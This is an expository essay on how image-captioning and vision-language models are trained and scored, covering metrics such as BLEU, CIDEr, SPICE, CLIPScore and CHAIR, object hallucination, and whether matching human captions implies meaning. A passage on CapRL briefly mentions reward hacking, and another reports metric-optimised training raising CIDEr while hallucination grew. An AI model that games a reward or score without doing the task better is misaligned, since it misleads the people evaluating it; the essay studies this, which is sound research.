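# Grounding and Meaning in Image-Captioning and Vision-Language Models

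## How image-captioning models learn from human captions

An image-captioning model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and produces a sentence describing it. Its developers gather a large number of photographs with descriptions that people wrote, called reference captions. They then adjust the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its output resembles those captions, rather than writing rules for how to describe things. They often grade the finished model with an agreement score, which measures how closely the model's caption for an image matches the reference captions for the same image.

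When a model correctly captions a photograph "a dog lying on a sofa", we can ask whether the sentence means that a dog is lying on a sofa, whether the model means it, and whether the model believes it. These are separate questions, because a photocopier can produce a meaningful English sentence without meaning anything by it, and a liar means what he says without believing it. For the model, the answers depend partly on philosophy and partly on how it produced the caption.

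### From pixels to words

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes an influential early design with two parts. The first, an image encoder, turns the grid into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The encoder is a convolutional network, which passes small pattern detectors over the picture, layer by layer. It is first trained to sort photographs into categories, so its vector contains a good deal of information about what kinds of things are in a picture before training on captions starts.

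The other half, the decoder, produces the sentence. It has a running memory (another vector) and a vocabulary in which every word has its own vector, of the same length as the image vector. For the dog photograph the steps go like this:

1. The image vector goes into the decoder and sets its memory.
2. A special start word goes in. The decoder computes a score $s_w$ for every word $w$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p(w) = e^{s_w} / \sum_v e^{s_v}$. Suppose "a" comes out on top.
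3. "a" goes in as the next input, the memory changes, and a fresh set of probabilities comes out, now with "dog" high, perhaps "brown" as well, and "aeroplane" close to zero.
4. The loop runs until the decoder produces a special stop word.

The probability of a whole caption $S$ for an image $I$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t} p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

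The simplest way to generate a caption is to choose the most likely word at each step. Vinyals and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step, in their case the best twenty. They found that choosing only the most likely word lowered their results by about two points on BLEU, one of the agreement scores. Most newer models use a transformer, a network that draws on all the earlier words at once, and work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They still generate captions one token at a time.

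When the decoder reaches "a dog lying on a", both the picture and the usual wording of English captions make "sofa" likely, and the design doesn't fix how much each contributes. Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, measured the image's influence by pairing partial captions with a completely different image and recording how far the next-word probabilities moved. In a design that uses the image only to set the decoder's starting memory, the image's influence faded quickly as the sentence grew. It faded much more slowly in a design that brings in the image vector just before each word is output. Yet in his first comparison of four designs, the one where the image's influence faded quickly produced the best captions, according to both automatic scores and human annotation.

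### What the annotators wrote

The best-known collection of reference captions belongs to COCO (Common Objects in Context), a set of photographs from Flickr. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe how they gathered just over a million captions from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most images got five captions from different people, and 5,000 test images got forty. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, and use at least eight words in each sentence. They were told not to start with "There is", give people proper names, or describe what might have happened in the past or future or what a person might say.

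A COCO caption, then, is a selective report in a house style. Chen and colleagues put a number on the selectiveness. Let $p$ be the probability that a worker uses a word, such as "elephant", given that the thing is in the picture, and assume that nobody uses the word when it isn't. If one worker's caption counts as a prediction of what $k$ others wrote, a suitably weighted recall for that word comes out as exactly $p$, and precision as

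$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)^k}$$

This simple model matched the real captions fairly closely. $p$ is high for "elephant", because people who see an elephant usually mention it, and low for "bright". So the word "sofa" in a reference caption is decent evidence of a sofa, but its absence is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since the worker may have thought the sofa unimportant or written "couch".

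Later collections gave annotators different instructions. For *DOCCI* (2024), annotators noted key features, wrote a draft and then elaborated it, aiming for descriptions so specific that each would fit only its own image. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), annotators speak their descriptions aloud and a language model standardises the transcript. Later annotators correct and extend text that a model has already merged, so the captions are still human, but a model has influenced their wording.

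### Training on the captions

The standard objective is next-token cross-entropy. During training the decoder receives the image and the first few words that an annotator wrote, $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1}$, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the annotator's next word:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(w^*_t \mid I, w^*_1, \dots, w^*_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the annotator wrote "sofa" and the model gave "sofa" a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the total loss.

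A model minimizes this loss by matching the frequencies with which annotators would continue a caption, given the picture. Suppose five annotators all start "a dog lying on a", and three continue with "sofa" and two with "couch". The loss for that word is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "sofa" and 0.4 to "couch". The model receives the picture as input, but the annotator's word is the only standard of correctness. If annotators regularly mistake one breed of dog for another, the ideal model under this loss reproduces the mistake at the same rate. Still, what annotators write depends heavily on what is in front of them, so a model can hardly predict their words well without information about the scene.

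Cross-entropy has a practical defect. In training the decoder always continues an annotator's words, while in use it continues its own, and errors pile up. It also optimises something other than the scores on which researchers compare their systems. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, dealt with both by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a number as reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more. Their reward $r$ was the agreement score itself, in particular CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. The loss is the negative of the expected reward, $L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w^s \sim p_\theta}[r(w^s)]$, where $w^s$ is a caption drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. The training step uses the estimate

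$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

in which $\hat{w}$ is the caption that the model would give in normal use. For the dog photograph the model might draw "a brown dog asleep on a couch" and give "a dog on a bed" as its normal output. Both go to CIDEr for comparison with the references. If the drawn caption scores higher, its words become more probable; if lower, less.

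Self-critical training raised the best CIDEr result on the COCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. In one comparison, it reached a CIDEr of 106.3, 17 per cent higher than the 90.9 reached with cross-entropy training. METEOR, which also measures agreement with human captions but was not part of the reward, rose by about 6 per cent, from 24.1 to 25.5. Rewarding CIDEr therefore improved METEOR too, but by less. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still trains with cross-entropy first and then with CIDEr as the reward.

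A different objective produces no sentences at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which learns to match images with texts. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, so the "captions" are whatever people happened to post beside a picture. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the members of each pair into vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ of length one. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$ is $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, with $\tau$ a learned scaling number, and the loss is

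$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_{ji}}} \right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ lies closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when text $i$ lies closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words, but learning was slow because people write so many different things next to a picture. Matching was far more efficient, but it also requires the model to learn less about each text. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, the model only has to capture what distinguishes the dog text from 32,767 mostly unrelated texts, and "dog" and "sofa", in any order, may be enough.

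### Language models with an image encoder attached

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Developers commonly build one by connecting an image encoder to a large language model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) froze the parameters of its image encoder and language model and trained only the connection between them. One module reduces the encoder's output to 64 vectors per image. New layers between the language model's existing ones draw on those vectors, and each new layer's output passes through a gate that multiplies it by $\tanh(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ starts at zero. Flamingo therefore begins training as exactly the text-only model, and the picture gains influence only as far as it helps to predict text. That text came from webpages and from image-text and video-text pairs on the web, none of which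 people had annotated for machine learning.

LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is simpler. The CLIP image encoder $g$ produces features for parts of an image $X_v$, and a single trained matrix $W$ converts them into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, giving $H_v = W \cdot g(X_v)$. The language model then processes these vectors as if they were extra words before or after the user's question. The first stage of training adjusts only $W$, using 595,000 web images with captions. The second adjusts both $W$ and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. Both stages use cross-entropy loss on the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats LLaVA as the minimal template for designs that centre on a language model.

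Such a system already has a language prior, the tendency to produce what is usual in text regardless of what the picture shows, before it processes its first image.

### Moving away from human references

Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write the 158,000 examples for LLaVA's second stage of training. GPT-4 received the COCO captions of an image and a list of objects with coordinates, but never the image itself, and wrote answers in the tone of someone looking at the picture. For the dog photograph, it might have received five captions and the positions of a dog and a couch, and added that the dog seems relaxed. Any such addition is based on what is usual for dogs on couches, but LLaVA's training treats it as the correct description of that particular photograph.

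Preference tuning does not need reference captions. A person or another model judges which of two captions of the same image is better, and trainers adjust the captioning model to make the preferred caption more probable relative to the other. The model is therefore trained towards what judges prefer, which can include detail or polish as well as truth.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to set a firmer standard by rewarding captions for being useful. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that cannot see the image uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about it, and the reward is the model's accuracy. If the caption contains "red frisbee", the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. A filter is meant to keep only questions that require information from the image. Part of the motive was to avoid reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting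 better at the task. *CapRL* found this problem when the reward was another model's rating of the caption. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

This looks like a real step from writing what people write to conveying what is there. But another vision-language model usually writes the questions and the answer key. In *LineupRL* (2026), which applies the recipe to charts of data over time, a vision-language model wrote 95,329 questions. Because the model would confidently answer its own questions wrongly, code checked every one against the raw numbers behind the chart. Only 23,436 questions, about a quarter, ended up in the training set. Questions about photographs can't be checked this way, because a photograph has no raw numbers behind it.

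Rewards of this kind also cause problems. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overlong descriptions and severe hallucinations (confident mention of things that aren't in the image) among the side effects of reinforcement learning for captioning, and proposes separate rewards for completeness and correctness. *BalCapRL* (2026) splits a caption into single claims, has a vision-language model check them against the image, and adds a score for language quality. It also rewards coverage of the key information in a reference caption, so the reference is now part of the reward instead of the text to imitate.

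### Target and yardstick

Reference captions have two roles, which are easy to confuse because COCO supplies captions for both. Models learn to produce them in training, and researchers score models' output against them in evaluation. Chen and colleagues kept the captions of the test images private, so a model can't simply memorise them. But the same sort of worker wrote the training and test captions, under the same seven instructions, so a model trained on COCO captions has already practised the style it will be scored against. Self-critical training goes further by using the evaluation metric itself as the training objective.

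Flamingo's results suggest roughly how much a model may gain from seeing COCO's human captions. Without examples from COCO, it reached a CIDEr score of 84.3 on that dataset. With 32 examples in its input and no change to its parameters, including those of the image encoder, it reached 113.8. The best system trained on the task scored 143.3. Some of Flamingo's gain may come from the examples making the task clearer, but a fair part probably comes from a better match to how COCO's annotators write. CIDEr also has limits as a measure. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) points out that traditional scores are computed without the image and rely on the assumption that the human captions reflect it perfectly.

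When a model trained and scored in these ways captions the dog photograph correctly, three rival explanations fit the same six words. The scene-tracking explanation is that the caption is right because the model's internal states carry information about the scene and shape the output because they carry it. The annotator-predicting explanation is that the model outputs what a human caption writer would probably write, including mistakes and omissions. The word-pattern explanation is that the model mostly continues familiar wording and takes only coarse cues from the picture, such as a pet and a living room.

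## What a match with human captions measures

An agreement score could track at least four properties of a caption: whether it uses the same words as the references, how close it comes to what most people would write about the picture, whether it is true, and whether it is useful to a reader. That reader may be blind and want to know what a photograph shows, or may want to find it in an album. The scores are useful because these properties usually go together, but they don't always. "There is an object" is true of nearly every photograph but useless as a caption, and if most annotators mistake a wolf for a dog, "dog" matches the consensus but is false.

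### Scores that compare text with text

BLEU comes from machine translation and is mostly about wording. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference. As Sarto and colleagues explain, a repeated word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so "a a a a a a" can't get full marks. With $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference, BLEU up to runs of $N$ words is

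$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big) \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N}$$

The first factor penalises short captions. Without it, the two words "a dog" would be perfect on single words and on pairs.

Suppose the reference caption for a photograph is "a dog lying on a sofa" and a model produces "a cat lying on a sofa". The model's caption is false, but it shares five of its six words with the reference, three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. Its BLEU-4 score is $(\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3})^{1/4}$, or about 0.54 out of 1. Another model produces "the pet sleeps across the couch", which is true of the photograph but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. More references would help the true caption, since somebody will probably have written "couch", but they wouldn't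 lower the false caption's score.

CIDEr aims at consensus, and does so on purpose. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, observed that the caption people like best is often not the one most like what people write, and they chose to measure the second. They reduce words to their stems and give each n-gram $k$ in a sentence $s$ the weight

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \, \log \frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

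where $h_k(s)$ is how often the n-gram occurs in $s$, $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset and $|I_k|$ is the number of images with that n-gram somewhere in their references. An n-gram that turns up for every image gets a weight of zero. The weights for n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n(s)$, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and those of the $m$ references, averaged again over lengths one to four:

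$$\text{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\| \, \|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

(Published figures usually come from a variant, CIDEr-D, on a stretched scale, which is why they can exceed 100.)

The weighting fixes one fault of BLEU, because matching "a" and "on" now adds very little to the score. But it can also score a false caption above a true one. Take a made-up dataset of 1,000 images in which "dog", "cat" and "lying" each appear in the references of 50 images, "sofa" in 20, "on" in 700 and "a" in all of them. If the reference is "a dog lying on a sofa", the single-word part of CIDEr for "a cat lying on a sofa" is 0.73. Suppose the dog is a beagle, and "beagle" appears in the references of only one image. "A beagle lying on a sofa" is true and more specific than the reference, but it gets 0.50, because a rare word missing from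 the reference lowers the score more than a common one.

Even the human judgments collected for CIDEr compared sentences with each other. Vedantam and colleagues showed workers a reference sentence and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. They did not tell the workers that the sentences described pictures, though some workers said they had imagined the scene.

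Models are now very good at this kind of typicality. Sarto and colleagues took one human caption per COCO test image and scored it against that image's other references. The human captions got a CIDEr score of 87.6, while BLIP-2, a vision-language model with extra training on COCO captions, got 146.0. The human captions were compared with four references instead of five, but CIDEr averages over references, so that should matter little. A more likely reason for the gap is that a model trained on captions from thousands of annotators comes closer to the average annotator than most individual annotators do.

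Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, wanted a score for what a caption claims. They pointed out that "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "a giraffe standing on top of a green field" have a run of five words in common, whereas two COCO captions of the same pot of vegetables had no words in common. SPICE first parses each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. Each item on the list is a tuple of one, two or three elements. If $T(c)$ is the set of tuples from the candidate, $T(S)$ the set from all the references together, and $M$ the number of tuples that match, then

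$$P = \frac{M}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{M}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

"A dog lying on a sofa" yields roughly four tuples: (dog), (sofa), (dog, lying) and (dog, on, sofa). The cat caption matches only (sofa), since SPICE gives no partial credit when one element of a tuple is wrong, so it scores 0.25. "The pet sleeps across the couch" also matches only one tuple of the four, because WordNet, the lexical database SPICE uses for synonyms, groups "couch" with "sofa" but not "pet" with "dog". The false caption and the true one therefore tie at 0.25. This is better than BLEU, which scores them 0.54 and 0, but the true caption should score higher. SPICE can't tell which caption is true because it doesn't use the image.

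### Scores that use the picture

*CLIPScore* (2021) drops the references altogether. It uses CLIP, the model that learned to match images with texts, to turn the image and the caption into vectors $v$ and $c$, and computes

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that CLIPScore can in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 2.5. A variant, RefCLIPScore, also uses the reference captions. For the dog photograph, CLIPScore ought to rate the caption about the sleeping pet above the one about the cat, because it compares each caption only with the image. CLIPScore is closer to a measure of truth than any of the metrics above, but CLIP may not have learned to tell a dog on a sofa from a sofa on a dog. LLaVA also gets its image features from CLIP, so if CLIP's image encoder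 loses a detail, LLaVA may leave it out of the caption and CLIPScore may fail to detect the omission.

The same CLIP vectors can give a rough measure of usefulness. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) counted how often a generated caption lay closer to its own image than to any other in the test set. This automates a test in which a listener must pick out the picture from its caption. But usefulness depends on the setting. *CLIPScore* reports good results for rating alt-text, which stands in for images on web pages, and weaker results for news captions, where a reader wants to know who is in the photograph and why it matters.

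A language model can also judge captions. Sarto and colleagues compare two metrics that work this way, CLAIR (2023) and FLEUR (2024). CLAIR gives GPT-3.5 the caption and the references, without the image, and asks it to rate how well they match. FLEUR gives LLaVA the image and the caption, without references. On one set of human correctness ratings, CLAIR's correlation was 0.61 and FLEUR's 0.64, compared with 0.38 for CIDEr. CLAIR uses the same kind of input as CIDEr, so a good part of CIDEr's weakness must come from its crude way of comparing sentences, and only the rest from not using the image.

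Access to the picture matters more for catching single errors. Sarto and colleagues also tested the metrics on FOIL, which pairs COCO captions with foils, copies made false by one wrong word. BLEU-4 scored the original above the foil 66 per cent of the time, CLAIR 81, CIDEr 86, CLIPScore 87 and FLEUR 97. FLEUR looks like the best of these at checking truth, at least for one-word errors. But its judge has its own language prior, so if the judge and the captioning model are both biased towards a fork beside every plate, FLEUR could miss an invented fork.

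### How closely the scores follow human ratings

*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 314 papers from 15 conferences and journals and found 71 automatic scores. Most papers relied on only five: BLEU, CIDEr, SPICE, METEOR (which also matches stems and synonyms) and ROUGE (which counts how much of the reference the caption recovers). Other scores have become more common in recent years.

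They then computed 20 of the scores themselves and compared them with human ratings of how well captions describe their images. The correlations here are mostly versions of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of captions and 0 when they agree on half. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.44 means agreement on about 72 per cent of pairs. The last column comes from a different test. People corrected model-written captions, and the score should rank the corrected version above the original.

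| Score | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Polaris | Corrected caption scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.306 | 0.462 | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 53.1% |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.390 | 0.512 | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.375 | 0.521 | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.509 | 67.6% |
| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.515 | 80.8% |
| EnsembEval | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.588 | 81.4% |

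Over all five sets of ratings in the study, the five popular scores' agreement with the ratings ranged from 0.10 to 0.52, which Berger and colleagues call weak. The results in the last column are worse. In judging whether a correction improved a caption, BLEU-4 did no better than chance and CIDEr did slightly better. CIDEr did far better on FOIL, perhaps because the true captions there were in the annotators' own wording, so the false word stood out. When a person corrected a model's caption, the correction did not necessarily bring the wording closer to the references.

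EnsembEval, in the bottom row, is Berger and colleagues' weighted sum of nine scores. They fitted the weights to ratings from Polaris, a collection of captions by ten models, and then tested the sum on other collections too. It had the highest correlation on all five sets, between 0.39 and 0.62, but beat the best single score by only 0.002 to 0.021. A weighted sum of the five popular scores gained almost nothing over CIDEr or SPICE alone. All five compare text with text, so they tend to make errors on the same captions. In one case from the survey, a caption correctly mentioned a blanket that no reference mentioned, which lowered its result on a score based partly on references.

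### Objects that aren't there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted one kind of falsehood directly. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

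The measure covers the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to one of the 80. An object counts as present if somebody outlined it or if a reference caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because people leave objects out of captions and also call many different things a "table". "A cat lying on a sofa" names two objects, one of them absent, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.5. "A sofa lying on a dog" scores 0, the best possible score, because both objects are present and the measure ignores the relation between them.

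Between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions in the main test named an absent object. The models date from 2018, but their results still show that standard scores can improve while hallucination gets worse. Self-critical training, which uses CIDEr as the reward, raised one strong model's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. Of the five models that Rohrbach and colleagues trained with and without self-critical training, hallucination rose in three, stayed level in one and fell slightly in the other. METEOR and SPICE also rose for the strong model, so none of the three scores reflected its increase in hallucination.

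For a photograph with no bench in it, one model's caption, "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", got a CIDEr of 0.87, while another model's caption that didn't mention a bench got 0.54. Across individual captions, the correlation with the absence of hallucinated objects was only 0.19 to 0.26 for CIDEr and 0.22 to 0.32 for SPICE. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites two other studies that found the standard scores too lenient on invented objects, and mentions a newer approach of asking the model yes-or-no questions about objects.

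Rohrbach and colleagues also looked at where the invented objects came from. They trained a classifier on the images alone and a language model on the captions alone, and checked which would have made the same mistake. For "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", with no fork in the picture, the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", while the classifier's predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Among variants of one model, those that hallucinated more made mistakes more like the language model's. This is some evidence for the word-pattern explanation, but only for the errors. A model that adds a fork because of word patterns may still have included "broccoli" because of the picture.

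Researchers still use CHAIR, but now on longer descriptions. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) ran it on 500 COCO images with descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) used the same limit and prompted the models to describe the image in detail. Rates from such tests aren't comparable with those from 2018. Suppose each object a model names has an independent 5 per cent chance of being absent from the image. A caption that names two objects then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, and a description that names fifteen has about a 54 per cent chance, even though the model is equally reliable per object. A model can therefore lower its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ by saying less.

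Sarto and colleagues still called hallucination a major challenge in 2025. They said the errors had also changed, and that newer models get relations wrong or invent details that a list of 80 objects doesn't cover. ALOHa, a 2024 measure, replaces the list with a language model that identifies the objects named in a caption, so it should detect invented objects of any kind, but not a wrong relation between two real ones.

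### Truth in a scene with known contents

Photographs don't come with a list of facts to check captions against, so *Going Beneath the Surface* (Xie, Sherborne and colleagues, 2020) used generated images. A program listed coloured shapes and their positions, then drew an image from each list. The researchers trained captioning models on about 200,000 of these images, with captions like "a circle is above a green rectangle". To score a new caption, they parsed it with a hand-built grammar of English, turned the parse into a logical statement and checked the statement against the list. A caption could therefore count as true even if it described something the reference captions didn't mention.

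Xie and colleagues compared this check with BLEU and SPICE, using ten references per image. When an image held a single shape, BLEU rose and levelled off together with truth, but with several shapes it was no longer informative. BLEU was about the same for captions that only said what was there and for captions about where things were, but fewer than 60 per cent of the spatial captions were true. Xie and colleagues explain that the training captions used only four spatial phrases, such as "above" and "to the left of", so at least one of the ten references was likely to contain whichever phrase the model used. A model can therefore match a reference without identifying where anything is. The model also did badly on numbers, with half of its statements about counts and 46 per cent of those about proportions being true. Its grammar was almost perfect from early in training.

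SPICE erred in the other direction, with its scores on the single-shape images drifting down late in training while the captions stayed true. It compares a caption with everything mentioned across all the references, so a short true caption scores lower because of what it leaves out.

A model can also score well on truth alone by writing captions that are always true, such as "There is a shape" or "at least zero shapes are blue". Xie and colleagues therefore scored diversity too, by comparing the range of constructions in the model's captions with the range in the generated references. Their method depends on complete knowledge of a tiny world, and the results don't carry over exactly to photographs. But they do show that a model can get a high BLEU score even when a large share of its captions are false.

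### The case for reference scores

People have reasons to keep using these scores. Collecting human judgements takes a lot of work. The 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge used 255,000 of them for only 17 entries, according to Anderson and colleagues. Human evaluation is also often not very careful. Of the 94 papers in Berger and colleagues' survey that used human ratings, six reported how far the raters agreed with one another. CIDEr takes almost no effort to run and gives the same captions the same score every time.

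A match with human captions also usually identifies the more accurate caption when the difference is large. Vedantam and colleagues collected human judgements on pairs of captions, and Berger and colleagues found that CIDEr agreed with 98 per cent of them when one caption belonged to the image and the other to a different image. Agreement fell to 65 per cent when two models had captioned the same image. People judged the captions on similarity to a reference, so even the 98 per cent shows only that CIDEr tracks consensus. But a caption from a random other photograph will nearly always be false of the image, so in those pairs the caption closer to the consensus is usually the more accurate one.

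Averaging over many images also helps, since a lucky "bench" in one caption and an unlucky "beagle" in another partly cancel out. Anderson and colleagues compared whole systems, using 15 entries to the COCO challenge plus the human captions. A system's CIDEr correlated at 0.81 with how correct people found its captions on average, and its SPICE at 0.89. With the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human's, CIDEr correlated at 0.43 and SPICE at 0.88. Rohrbach and colleagues' results also support this. Among five of their six main models trained with cross-entropy, a higher CIDEr always goes with a smaller share of captions containing an invented object. The share falls from 17.7 to 8.3 per cent as CIDEr rises from 90.8 to 113.7. That makes sense if a model needs information about the scene to predict what annotators write.

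So CIDEr is a reasonable guide to truth when the systems write in a similar style, the test set is large and no system was trained to maximize CIDEr. Self-critical training does maximize it, and recent vision-language models tend to write in different styles. When Sarto and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe the COCO test images briefly, it wrote 14.5 words on average and scored 69.6 on CIDEr. With the default prompt, it wrote about 50 words per image and scored 0.3. Its CLIPScore, which doesn't depend on the annotators' style, rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.813.

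## The argument from matching captions to meaning

When a captioning model does well on scores like these, it is tempting to conclude that it means what it writes. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The model's captions match the captions that people write for the same pictures.
2. People's captions express what they see and believe.
3. The best explanation of the match is that the model is in a state similar to the one that leads a person to write such a caption.
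4. So the model means what it says.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. We often reason this way about other people. If a stranger looks at a photograph and writes "a dog lying on a sofa", we infer that she saw a dog. But the inference fails if something else explains the match between caption and image equally well, and what we know about people may not hold for models.

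### The match, and what people express

It is hard to doubt that current models' captions match human ones, even allowing for the weakness of the scores. But individual captions can match while the whole collection looks quite unlike what people produce. Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* that two people rarely write the same sentence. Vinyals and colleagues found that their model's top caption was word for word a sentence from the training data 80 per cent of the time, so many of its captions read like human writing because a person had written them. The figure fell to 60 per cent when they cut the number of partial sentences in the beam search from twenty to three.

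People's captions mostly express what they see and believe, but the part on which people agree may express very little. Zitnick and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a man with a beer. The longer captions mention his two hands, his white T-shirt, his black curly hair or the label on the bottle, while nearly all the shorter ones describe just a man holding a beer. A model that matches this consensus reproduces only the least detailed description. Some training text, such as the answers that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA, isn't written by people.

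Even if the model is in a state like the annotator's, it may not mean anything by its caption. An internal state might vary with the presence of dogs without being about dogs, and philosophers disagree about what else it would need to be about them. But the argument has a problem before this step, because the match between captions could have explanations other than a similar state.

### Three explanations of the same captions

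To see how the scene-tracking, annotator-predicting and word-pattern explanations can fit the same data, pretend that every picture has just one caption. Let $h(I)$ be the correct caption for what is in image $I$, $a(I)$ the caption that annotators would write, and $c(I)$ a coarse summary of the picture, such as "pet, living room". A purely scene-tracking model writes $h(I)$. A purely annotator-predicting model writes $a(I)$, and a purely word-pattern model writes $m(c(I))$, the most familiar wording for that summary. If the annotators made no mistakes and the coarse summary was enough to settle the wording, then for every training image

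$$h(I) = a(I) = m(c(I))$$

The three models write the same captions and have the same loss, so the training data can't tell us which one we have. They come apart only on other photographs:

| Photograph | Scene-tracking | Annotator-predicting | Word-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a sofa | "a dog lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" |
| A dog under a sofa | "a dog lying under a sofa" | "a dog lying under a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" |
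| A coyote on a sofa, which most annotators take for a dog | "a coyote lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" | "a dog lying on a sofa" |

A real model can use both the picture and learned associations. It might write "dog" because of the animal in the picture and "sofa" because dogs in living rooms usually lie on sofas. It might also track the scene to predict what the annotators would write.

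### Borrowed captions

In 2015 researchers tried a method that comes close to the word-pattern explanation in its pure form. They captioned photographs with sentences that people had written about other photographs. In the version that *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) describes, the program finds the 90 training images whose image vectors are most similar to that of the new picture. With five captions each, they supply a set $C$ of 450 candidates. The program outputs the candidate that has most in common with the rest:

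$$c^* = \underset{c \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{c' \in C} \text{Sim}(c, c')$$

Here $\text{Sim}$ measures the overlap in words and phrases, which *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015) computed with CIDEr and BLEU. Copying a caption from the most similar image worked badly. The consensus caption works better because it would fit many similar images, so it is less likely to include a detail that is wrong for the new image.

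Zitnick and colleagues report that human judges rated 21.6 per cent of borrowed captions as equal to or better than a caption that a person had written for the image. The best system that generated its own captions reached 27.3 per cent. Neither result is close to human quality, since the judges preferred the human caption in more than seven cases out of ten. But borrowing scored about four-fifths as high as the best generating system. Every borrowed caption expressed what somebody had seen in a different photograph. Zitnick and colleagues conclude that systems which borrow captions clearly don't demonstrate a deep understanding of language or of pictures.

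Borrowing does use the picture, and it works only for short captions.

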